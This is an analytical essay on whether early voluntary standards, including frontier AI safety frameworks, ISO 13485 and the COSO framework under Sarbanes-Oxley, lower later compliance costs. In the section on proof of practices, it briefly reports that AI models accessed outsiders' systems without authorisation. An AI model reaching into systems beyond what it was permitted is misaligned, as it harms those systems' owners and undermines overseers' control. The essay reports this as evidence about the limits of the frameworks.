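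They would then need to measure the cost of replacing those practices, including staff time and new contracts, separately from what every firm spent on the new law. If lock-in is real, firms that had used the old practice for longer should have paid more to make the same change. If certificates create false confidence, certified firms should have started their legal preparations later than similar uncertified firms. For the case to hold, the firms that waited would also need to have lower total costs, including any rush fees and lost sales.

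## The case that early adoption changes the law that follows

The third position is that early adopters help shape the law, because lawmakers look to existing practice to judge what is feasible, and the firms are usually eager to explain what they do. In both earlier arguments, the law is fixed, and a firm can only guess how much of it an early standard will cover.

In the first section's algebra, W was the cost of meeting the law from scratch, c was the carry-over, and neither depended on the firm. If lawmakers copy the leading firms, c rises for any firm that shares the leaders' practices. If they also settle for a weaker law, W falls for everyone, so early adopters could make regulation cheaper without gaining any advantage over competitors that did nothing.

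### A leading firm that commits first

In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) model this with two competing firms and a regulator. Quality can mean safety or low pollution. All buyers prefer higher quality, but some will pay more for it, so one firm sells a better product and the other a cheaper one. The regulator sets a minimum quality to maximize the total benefit to buyers and firms.

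Suppose first that the regulator sets the minimum, then both firms choose their quality, and then they set prices. The minimum forces the weaker firm to improve. This makes the two products more alike, which sharpens price competition, and the leader improves its product to stay ahead. In an earlier working paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell found that a minimum raises the quality of both products and total welfare but lowers the industry's profits. The leader therefore has a reason to dislike a strict minimum that it already meets, because the minimum brings its rival's quality closer to its own.

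If the leader commits to a quality before the regulator acts, the regulator can no longer use a stricter minimum to make the leader raise its quality, so strictness achieves less. The leader can also foresee how the regulator will respond and choose its quality accordingly. Lutz and colleagues conclude that the regulator sets a weaker minimum and that welfare falls.

The figures below show how this works, using a textbook version of the model rather than the paper's own. In this version, a buyer gains *θs* − *p* from a product of quality *s* at price *p*, where *θ* varies evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. Quality *s* costs a firm *s*²/2 however much it sells, and the regulator wants to keep both firms in business. The figures are in thousandths, and only the comparison between columns matters.

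| | No minimum | Regulator moves first | Leader commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 253 | 264 | 243 |
| Rival's quality (equal to any legal minimum) | 48 | 96 | 94 |
| Leader's profit | 24.4 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Rival's profit | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers' gain | 43.2 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Total, before rounding | 69.2 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

The regulator raises the minimum until the rival just breaks even. The rival earns more when its product is further in quality from the leader's, because the two then compete less on price. A better leading product therefore allows the regulator to set a higher minimum. To keep the minimum down, the leader commits to a lower quality than it would otherwise have chosen. The minimum falls by 2%, buyers lose 5% of their gain and the leader's profit rises by about 1%. These effects are small, and the leader would still prefer no law at all.

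The model applies only if the leader can commit to its choice. A factory or a long contract might be a real commitment, but a published policy that a company can rewrite next month is a weak one. The regulator in the model also knows exactly what quality costs, which real regulators often don't. A firm that adopts a demanding practice early may show them that it is affordable, which could lead to a stricter law.

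Lutz and colleagues also warn about long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the start of the detailed rules. A delay gives leading firms more time to commit. The EU AI Act has such a gap before its high-risk requirements begin.

### Preventing a law, or asking for a strict one

Firms may also volunteer in order to avoid a law altogether. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat lobbying for regulation as a cost that consumers pay only if they expect to gain enough from it. Firms first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to organise. In a simple version, a law would be worth *B* to consumers, the voluntary restraint is worth *V* and organising costs *F*. Consumers will not bother to campaign if

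*B* − *V* < *F*.

Suppose a law would be worth €10 million to consumers, and a successful campaign for it would cost them €3 million. Firms can prevent the campaign with voluntary restraint worth a little over €7 million to consumers. Consumers end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won, and firms avoid the rest of the law. Self-regulation need not harm anyone in this case, unlike in the quality model, where buyers lose.

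Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew. This supports the idea that firms restrain themselves when they expect a law, but not the idea that their restraint prevents the law.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials responded to descriptions of voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured what people would push for, which can be quite different from what a legislature passes.

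The whole industry needs to join, but each firm may gain by staying out. Suppose ten firms each face an 80% chance of a law that would cost them €1,000,000. A voluntary programme would cost each firm €300,000 and, if they all joined, reduce the chance of a law to 40%. This would lower each firm's expected cost from the law by €400,000, which is more than the programme costs. But a firm that stayed out while the other nine joined might get most of that benefit without paying for the programme.

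Leading firms sometimes want a strict law. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. The firm gains if the market price rises by more than its average cost and it does not lose too many sales. For example, a rule might add €1 a unit to a large firm's costs and €5 to its small competitors' costs. If the competitors cut back and the price rises by €3, the large firm makes €2 more on each unit. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) models a market with fixed set-up costs in which a competitor may leave entirely.

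An early adopter with high carry-over is in a similar position to Salop and Scheffman's large firm. It has already paid for much of the work, so a law based on its practices would cost it less from then on than it would cost its competitors. It therefore has a reason to lobby for such a law, even if the early work raised its total cost.

### From company policies to California's SB 53

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is a useful test because companies wrote their own safety rules before laws required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and described the safeguards a model would need if it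 crossed one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. There was no penalty for breaking a promise.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts working under the European Commission wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to explain how to meet these requirements. The code is voluntary. A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not give a presumption of conformity.

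California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the three texts. Its EU column covers what signatories of the code must do.

| Practice | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with thresholds | Promised, for publication | Duty to write one and send it to the Commission's AI Office | Duty to write, publish and follow one |
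| Risk assessment before release | Promised | Duty, with a report to the AI Office on each model | Duty to publish a summary with each new frontier model |
| Outside evaluators | Each company decides | Duty, with exceptions | Duty to explain how the company uses them |
| Reporting serious incidents | No deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
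| Regular reports on risks from internal use | None | No separate periodic report | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework and the risk assessments began as company practices and became legal duties. The reporting deadlines, the regular reports to California and the penalties were new. A company that had a working framework in 2024 had a head start on the central requirement of both texts, but it still had to set up channels to regulators and gather information quickly enough to meet the reporting deadlines.

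*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that California's SB 53 relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. Under this design, an unusually large share of a company's earlier voluntary work carries over to compliance, because the company can satisfy much of the law with a document it wrote itself.

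However, the same promises can be riskier to make once they are legally binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so a company that made many specific promises in 2023 has more ways to break the law than one that made a few vague ones. Early adopters may respond by removing promises, which is a form of rework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that California has to decide how detailed frameworks must be as it begins to implement the law. If the state asks for more detail, companies will need to rewrite some of the early frameworks.

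Neither the code nor SB 53 includes an estimate of what compliance would cost a company that already had a framework. The number of duties that carried over is a poor guide to that cost, because a few people can write a framework in weeks, while testing a model against it may take a large team.

It is also hard to tell how far the companies influenced the law. When the first frameworks appeared, the EU was already negotiating the AI Act and the British government was asking companies to publish their safety policies, so some companies may have been preparing for rules they expected. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The change fits Lutz and colleagues' prediction that a regulator will weaken its rules after leading firms commit,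 but fear of a second veto and ordinary lobbying could explain it just as well.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far preferred promises to rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

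1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is close to how listed American companies check their financial accounts. It adds a good deal to a company's duties about who does the checking, but little about what counts as safe.

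In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors could start work a month before the companies finish the standards for the controls that the auditors have to check.

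The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Its signatories disagree about its purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the administration intended its new AI task force to prevent excessive rules. An official who hoped to avoid legislation would have good reason to set up such an accord, and having every major American developer sign it would help, given the experiments' findings on industry-wide programmes.

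Yet the accord has not stopped members of Congress from proposing stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that existed by early December, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, a series of security incidents has probably made people value a law more, so the companies would have to offer more restraint to prevent one.

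Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act is closest to what companies already do, so more of their existing practices would carry over. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (short documents describing a model). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep more control over their thresholds.

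Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In June 2026, Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. A company that has shared its models early would already have a process for doing so, but under the Act the government could refuse to approve a release.

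Companies' own work would count least under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards that the government sets. A company's own thresholds would help only if they matched those standards. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. That would give companies time to prepare, but it is also the kind of delay that worries Lutz and colleagues.

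The companies may also try to shape the rules through a body of their own. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. If a later law relied on the new body's tests, the founding companies would probably have little to redo, while outside competitors would have to learn a system they had not helped design.

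### Proof that the practices work, or a low bar

One reading of this history is that early adoption made the later laws cheaper to comply with because it helped lawmakers avoid mistakes. Companies tried out safety frameworks before any law required them, which gave legislators something workable to copy. Without those examples, legislators might have written requirements that nobody could meet, or waited longer to write any. The laws also went further than the companies had promised, especially on reporting incidents.

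The other reading is that the companies decided how much safety the law would require. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, objects that a few powerful developers write their own safeguards with almost no oversight. It calls for government agencies to define levels of hazard and the protections each level requires, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Under that system, an early adopter might have to replace its thresholds even if it had followed them perfectly.

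The fact that lawmakers copied a practice is weak evidence that it works. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first companies to publish safety frameworks, yet in 2026, as Mascellino notes, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had accessed outsiders' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of its own. The frameworks may still have prevented worse incidents, but their inclusion in law mainly shows that legislators found them acceptable and companies could tolerate them.

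A leading company's support for regulation does not settle the matter either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has already done voluntarily to follow them. A company would do this whether it believed in its own safety practices or wanted to raise its rivals' costs. SB 53's revenue threshold and the original FRONTIER bill's focus on the largest developers make it unlikely that the aim is to burden small competitors, though large competitors with weaker practices could still have more to do to comply.

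Most firms considering ISO/IEC 42001 are too small to influence later law. If the leading companies' practices become law, a smaller firm benefits from having already adopted similar ones. But a weaker or better-designed law would help it just as much if it had waited.

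## Sarbanes-Oxley: did preparation lower the cost of compliance?

American law on financial controls is a useful test of the first two positions. Companies had a voluntary standard for ten years before Congress made them report on their controls, and the law was so expensive to comply with that many people tried to measure the cost. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The act's most disputed part, Section 404, deals with internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company may bar the employee who approves an invoice from also sending the payment.

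### Two duties and a voluntary framework

Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls and give an opinion on them, which accountants call an attestation. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator.

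Managers who have to declare their controls effective need a standard to judge them against. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five private accounting and finance associations, had published a framework for judging internal controls in 1992, though no law required anyone to use it. It has five components: the conduct and organisation of the company's leadership, risk assessment, the controls themselves, information flow, and monitoring of whether the controls work. In 2003 the SEC's rules for Section 404 required managers to use a recognised framework that had been developed with public consultation, and the SEC said that COSO's qualified. Companies could choose another, but most chose COSO's.

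A company that already used COSO could therefore keep its framework when the law took effect. But the SEC had accepted COSO only as a standard for evaluating controls, and the company still had to prove that its controls met it. Bank Director's *Growth Milestone Comes With Crucial FDICIA Requirements* describes the criteria as a "fairly broad outline". A company might have followed them for years without recording who performed each control or testing whether it worked. It also couldn't know how its auditor would test the controls, because the PCAOB didn't adopt its first standard for that work, Auditing Standard No. 2, until 2004, the year larger companies first had to comply.

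In *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*, a review of research on the subject, Franklin reports that 224 companies surveyed in July 2004 expected to spend an extra $3 million each on average in the first year. Franklin also describes Lockheed Martin, which made nearly 90% of its sales to the US government and already had to demonstrate its internal controls in annual audits. Even with that experience, its audit fees rose 78%, from $8.3 million in 2003 to $14.8 million in 2004.

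That is less than the average rise of 103% that Kealey reports in *SOA Attestation* for a sample of Fortune 1000 companies over the same period. Perhaps Lockheed's history helped a little, but one company isn't enough to show this, and the government's auditors had been checking its contracts for a different purpose.

### The SEC staff's survey

The most detailed cost figures come from the SEC's economists. *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (SEC, 2009) examined whether two reforms in 2007 had made compliance cheaper. The SEC had given managers guidance on concentrating their checks where a serious error was most likely, and the PCAOB had replaced its 2004 standard with a less demanding one, Auditing Standard No. 5. SEC staff surveyed finance executives in December 2008 and January 2009 and received 3,138 responses. About 35% of the companies they approached replied, compared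 with roughly 5% in earlier surveys.

Companies that had to comply with both parts of Section 404 reported these costs:

| | Last year before the reforms | First year after | Next year (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, mean | $2.87m | $2.33m | $2.03m |
| Total, median | $1.19m | $1.04m | $0.90m |
| Employees' time, mean | $1.53m | $1.35m | $1.22m |
| Audit of controls, mean | $0.82m | $0.65m | $0.58m |
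| Outside consultants and other vendors, mean | $0.44m | $0.31m | $0.22m |

The mean total fell by 19% in the first year after the reforms. The components do not add up to the total, partly because different numbers of companies answered each question and partly because the table omits smaller items such as software and travel.

The figures are less certain than they look, and those in the last column are forecasts. Employees' time was the largest item, and the staff priced every hour of it at $121, so a different hourly rate would change the totals considerably. Many companies keep no separate record of those hours. Companies also had to guess how much of their audit fee went on controls, because auditors check the controls and the accounts together. The staff could check only total audit fees against public filings, and the companies' answers were close to the filed amounts.

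The mix of companies also changed between the columns, and smaller companies spend less. The staff therefore split the sample by size and found the same downward trend, though the fall in the total was not statistically significant for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. The decline could still have come from the lighter rules in 2008, the companies' extra year of practice, or both.

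### First-year and second-year costs

To separate the two, the staff compared companies with the same amount of experience before and after the reforms. These are the mean costs for companies with $50 million to $150 million of publicly held shares:

| Year of compliance with 404(b) | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| First | $755,000 | $760,000 |
| Second | $1,079,000 | $537,000 |
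| Third or later | $774,000 | $785,000 |

First-year costs did not fall, but second-year costs halved. Among companies with $150 million to $700 million of publicly held shares, the mean first-year cost again showed no significant change, and the second-year mean fell by 30%. Among the largest companies, the first-year mean fell from $10.8 million to $4.3 million, while the second-year mean rose from $2.8 million to $6.4 million. Some of these groups contain only 20 to 70 companies, and each group contains different companies, so a few very large bills could account for much of the change.

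The effect of experience is clearer when compliance costs are measured as a share of each company's assets. The smaller companies spent 0.79% of their assets on compliance in their first year, 0.58% in their second, and about the same share after that. In the middle group, the share fell from 0.61% in the first year to 0.39% in the second and 0.27% by the fourth.

The first row of the table matters most for the question of whether to wait. A company that first complied after the reforms had a lighter audit standard, official guidance and three years of other companies' mistakes to learn from. The SEC staff cite research by Kinney and Shepardson, who found that first-time companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006, but by only 54% in 2007 under the new standard. In the staff's own survey, the smaller companies that first complied after the reforms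 paid 30% less for the audit of their controls. But they reported slightly more hours of their own employees' time, and their total cost was the same. With only 50 companies in one group and 62 in the other, the survey could easily have missed a moderate saving.

Some of the fall in cost after the first year is the end of one-off work, so the fall doesn't prove that practice lowers costs or that a company should start before the law applies. By these averages, a company with $100 million in assets would spend $790,000 in its first year and $580,000 in its second. If the whole $210,000 difference were set-up, doing that work a year early would make the first compulsory year 27% cheaper but leave the total cost unchanged.

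The rest of the fall in costs may come from learning, but of a kind that is hard to do in advance. By its second year, a company has seen which records its auditor accepted and which controls the auditor tested. A company preparing in 2003 had no auditor's opinion to learn from, and no auditing standard until the following year.

One better reason to expect savings from early work is that some American companies had let their accounting controls decay, although the law had required adequate controls since 1977, long before anyone had to report on them. The SEC staff point out that part of what companies reported as the cost of Section 404 may have been "deferred maintenance". A company that had taken COSO seriously in the 1990s would have had less to catch up on in 2004, but it would have paid for the maintenance earlier. Nobody seems to have compared the cost of maintaining controls early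 with the cost of catching up later.

### Companies about to lose their exemption

Many smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation until they outgrow the exemption, so each year some can anticipate the requirement and prepare for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied audit fees at a random sample of 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2020 and 2022 (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). The median rise in fees was $80,000 in the year before companies lost the exemption, $219,000 in the year they lost it and $47,000 in the year after.

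Auditors, academics and members of company audit committees told GAO that exempt companies sometimes pay for an early look at their controls, which could explain the first $80,000. Growth may also explain some of that amount, since companies usually lose the exemption by getting larger, and larger companies pay more for audits. After controlling for revenue, GAO found that audit fees were 19% higher without the exemption.

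The early spending saved money only if the same companies would have paid more by waiting. The table shows how far fees rose above their level two years before the change, in thousands of dollars. It treats GAO's three medians as one company's fees, which is a simplification because the median company may differ each year. The first row is based on GAO's figures, and the others are invented.

| | Year before | First required year | Following year | Three-year total |
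|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares early | 80 | 299 | 346 | 725 |
| Waits; preparation would not have helped | 0 | 299 | 346 | 645 |
| Waits; pays the same $80,000 later | 0 | 379 | 346 | 725 |
| Waits; pays an extra $150,000 later | 0 | 449 | 346 | 795 |

Preparing early wasted $80,000 in the second row, moved the cost by a year in the third, and saved $70,000 in the fourth. GAO's data fit all three cases because the sample has no comparison group that did not prepare. GAO could have checked whether companies whose costs rose more early on paid less later than similar companies whose costs rose less, but it reported only the medians.

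Audit fees levelled off after the change, but the median company's fee never fell back to its old level. A company that buys a full attestation a year early therefore pays for an extra year of it, and needs a lasting reduction in later fees to recover the money. However, GAO measured only audit fees, and early work might save more on employees' time. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that it expected losing the exemption to add $400,000 in internal costs and double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million.

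Companies can also mistime their preparation, because the exemption depends partly on the value of their publicly held shares on a single day each year. Participants in a small-business forum complained that this makes it hard to plan for the cost, according to the SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

### Banks that had done it before

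Banks offer a more direct test. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) required managers of banks with at least $500 million in assets to report on their financial controls, and required an outside accountant to attest to the report. When Section 404 took effect, these banks had followed similar rules for about ten years. They were not strictly early adopters, because the law had required them to comply, but if familiarity makes a new control law cheap to meet, Section 404 should have been cheap for them.

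The best-known research on these rules is about reporting quality. Altamuro and Beatty (2010), in *How does internal control regulation affect financial reporting?*, compared banks above the threshold with exempt banks over the seven years before and after the law. At the banks that had to comply, the money set aside for bad loans became a better predictor of later write-offs, and earnings a better predictor of future cash flows. The gains were larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when auditors are present anyway. They also found that the banks' accounts became less cautious, so whether quality improved depends on how one defines it. LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, questioned whether the control rules had caused these changes.

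If Altamuro and Beatty are right, the earlier law left banks with better controls than they would otherwise have had, as supporters of early adoption would hope. But Altamuro and Beatty did not measure what the banks paid to comply in 2004.

Congress modelled Section 404 on the bank rules, but a community bankers' association still described complying with it as a tremendous burden, in testimony reported in CCBJ's *Sarbanes-Oxley Impact On Banks Under Review*. The main difficulty was the audit. An expert quoted by BankersOnline explained that under the 1991 law the auditor gave an opinion only on what managers said about their controls, while Sarbanes-Oxley required the auditor to judge the controls directly by examining their design and testing them. A bank could reuse its managers' assessment, but it still needed the new audit work.

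Evidence on what banks actually paid is indirect and mixed. Kealey puts the average first-year rate for auditing controls at $0.13 for financial firms and $0.49 for the full Fortune 1000 sample. The supporters would predict a gap in this direction, and it is large, but such rates depend on the denominator. Banks hold enormous assets relative to the amount of accounting they do, so their costs would look low per dollar of assets regardless of their history.

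Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan (2017), in *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?*, found that banks pay lower audit fees than similar firms and disclose fewer serious weaknesses in their controls. They attribute this to regulation and supervision in general, which let auditors do less. If so, a bank's low fees in 2004 may have been due more to government supervision than to practice under the 1991 law. *The Effect of Regulation and Financial Distress on Banks' Auditor Fees* (2019) reports that Sarbanes-Oxley significantly raised audit costs for larger banks, which were the most likely to have had experience under the 1991 law.

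A cleaner test would compare how much costs rose in 2004 at listed banks just above and just below $500 million in assets. There may be too few banks for this, since a bank that small would often have had less than $75 million in publicly held shares, the level at which the auditor's attestation became compulsory.

### Small companies that volunteered

Exempt companies may still ask their auditor for an attestation, and these volunteers are the closest parallel in American financial law to early adopters of an AI standard. Neither official study shows whether volunteering early lowered later costs. The SEC staff had usable data on about 100 small companies with an attestation, but these included both volunteers and companies that had once been larger and were still required to have one. GAO excluded every company that had volunteered before losing the exemption. That was sensible for studying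 what happened when attestation began, but those companies' later costs would have been the most informative.

The data needed to test this now exist. Since April 2020, a box on the front of each company's annual report has shown whether the report includes an auditor's attestation. Researchers could follow companies that volunteered for attestation while exempt and later lost the exemption, and compare their fees over several years with those of similar companies that waited. They would have to correct for selection, since companies with tidy accounts have the least to fear from an auditor's inspection of their controls and may be more likely to volunteer.

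Companies may volunteer for reasons other than cheaper compliance. Representatives of two credit-rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary attestation would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, though a third agency said it might not affect the company's rating.

Other companies started early unintentionally. The SEC first told small companies to begin complying for financial years ending on or after 15 April 2005. It then postponed the date, as the EU has done with the AI Act's high-risk rules, but some companies had already begun. In the SEC staff's survey, small companies subject only to the managers' assessment reported a median cost of $111,000 for the last year before the 2007 reforms, when most small companies did not yet have to comply, and $162,000 for the first year after the reforms.

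These figures come from different sets of companies, and the staff warn that the companies with early costs may not be typical. Following the early starters into 2008 and comparing them with the rest would have been a fair test of whether early work lowered later costs. The selection problem would have been smaller because these companies presumably started early because of the timetable rather than an unusual keenness on financial controls.

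### When the rules got lighter

Early preparers under Sarbanes-Oxley twice saw the government require less than it had first announced. The advertising firms in Belgium had the opposite problem, because their scheme did too little to satisfy the law.

The first reversal came in 2007, when a new audit standard, Auditing Standard No. 5, directed auditors to fit their testing to the size of the company, drop unnecessary procedures and concentrate on the most serious risks. A company that had prepared for the 2004 standard by documenting and testing almost everything had done more than it needed to. It could not recover the money spent on the extra work, but it had little to rebuild, because stopping a redundant test costs much less than designing a new one. Companies could keep using COSO throughout the change.

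The new standard made earlier work more valuable in one respect, because it gave auditors more freedom to rely on checks that a company's own staff had done. Companies in the survey were increasingly arranging their work so that auditors could rely on it. A company with well-kept test records could use them to reduce its audit fees. Companies reported testing slightly fewer controls on average but keeping slightly more documentation.

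The second reversal was harder on companies that had prepared. The SEC repeatedly postponed the small companies' deadlines between 2003 and 2009. Their managers had to start assessing controls at the end of 2007, more than two and a half years after the original date. The companies never had to get an auditor's attestation, because in July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares.

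A small company that was ready in April 2005 did eventually benefit from its list of risks, written controls and managers' tests, because Section 404(a) still applied. But it had to pay to maintain them in the meantime, and the SEC published new guidance before they were due. Any money it had spent on rehearsing the auditor's attestation solely to comply with the law was wasted, because that requirement no longer existed.

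In the survey, 73% of all respondents, and 57% of those at the smallest companies, thought that complying with Section 404 had improved their controls. About half thought it had improved fraud prevention and detection. But most of the executives who answered an optional question on the subject thought the costs outweighed the benefits, and executives at small companies had a less favorable view than those at large ones.

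Lawmakers and regulators have kept narrowing the duty. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted some companies with low revenues. Since January 2026, higher asset thresholds have also freed some banks from both the managers' report and the auditor's opinion, according to Forvis Mazars' *FDICIA Part 363 Has Changed, But the Risk Hasn’t* (2026). The firm reasonably advises these banks to keep strong controls anyway, though it also earns money from checking controls.

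In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies. It would require an auditor's attestation only from its top class of companies, and would raise the threshold for that class from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of public companies would fall below the new threshold, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress may not have given it the power to exempt so many.

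If the SEC adopts the proposal, a company with $1 billion of publicly held shares could drop the auditor's attestation it has paid for since 2004, but its managers would still have to assess its controls every year. For more than twenty years, the law has consistently required companies to have working controls and to know whether they work. Governments have mostly changed which companies must pay an outsider to confirm this and how much the outsider must check. A company that built its controls early but delayed the attestation until its date was certain would have spent the least on work that later became unnecessary.

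## Medical devices: when the regulator adopts the standard

The SEC let companies use COSO's framework, but the FDA went further with medical devices and made a voluntary standard the core of the law. If adopting a standard early ever lowers the cost of complying with later regulation, it should do so here.

### Thirty years side by side

The FDA has required device makers to follow set manufacturing practices since 1978. In 1990 Congress let it regulate design as well, because faulty design had caused a significant share of recalls. In October 1996 the agency used this power to issue the Quality System Regulation, which covered devices from design to servicing. In the same year ISO published the first version of ISO 13485, the regulation's voluntary counterpart. In the introduction to its new rule, the FDA (2024) says that it worked with ISO's committee while writing the 1996 regulation,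 and that each revision of ISO 13485 brought the standard closer to that regulation.

The regulation and ISO 13485 had largely the same requirements, but many companies had to comply with them separately. Any company selling devices in the United States had to follow the regulation, and many foreign regulators expected ISO 13485. A company that sold both there and abroad might audit itself twice, train its staff twice and keep the same information in differently named files.

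The FDA ended this gradually. In a 2012 pilot, it accepted ISO 13485 audit reports from manufacturers. It then joined the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one outside audit can serve the regulators of five countries. That experience persuaded the agency that ISO 13485 needed few American additions. It proposed the change in 2022 and published the final rule in February 2024. Companies said the proposed year of preparation was too short, so the FDA gave them two, and the rule took effect on 2 February 2026.

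Carry-over was high because the FDA had helped to write ISO 13485 and had spent years watching how audits against it worked. Few other standards have that advantage. The companies also had a different motive from a firm that adopts an AI standard to prepare for a law. Many used ISO 13485 to sell abroad, and nobody in 1996 could have known that the FDA would adopt it thirty years later.

### Ready for $409

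The FDA's final analysis of the rule's economic impact, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, covers 25,294 establishments (individual sites such as factories). The agency assumed that 19,942 already followed both the old regulation and ISO 13485. Each of these would need an expert to spend about 22 minutes finding the new rule and 2.2 hours reading its 30,000 words. At $157.48 an hour, a lawyer's average wage doubled to cover overheads, this would cost each establishment $409.

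The other 5,352 were American sites with fewer than ten employees, which the FDA assumed did not follow ISO 13485. They would also have to learn the standard and change their paperwork:

| One-off cost per site | Already follows ISO 13485 | Does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading the rule | $409 | $409 |
| Three-day training course | none | $2,796 |
| Software | none | $690 |
| Updating documents (40 hours) | none | $6,300 |
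| Total | $409 | $10,195 |

On these figures, already following the standard cut the cost of the change by 96%. Both totals are probably too low, because the software was the cheapest the FDA could find and the $409 assumes that the expert reads the material and finds nothing to change. However, according to Craven (2025), in *MedCon*, FDA officials told a conference that the two rules were similar, but not so similar that companies should expect to have no work to do.

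### Where the $540 million comes from

The FDA estimated that the rule would save industry about $540 million a year, because companies would no longer have to maintain two sets of practices. It estimated the costs to industry and to itself at $8.2 million a year, with the one-off costs spread over ten years.

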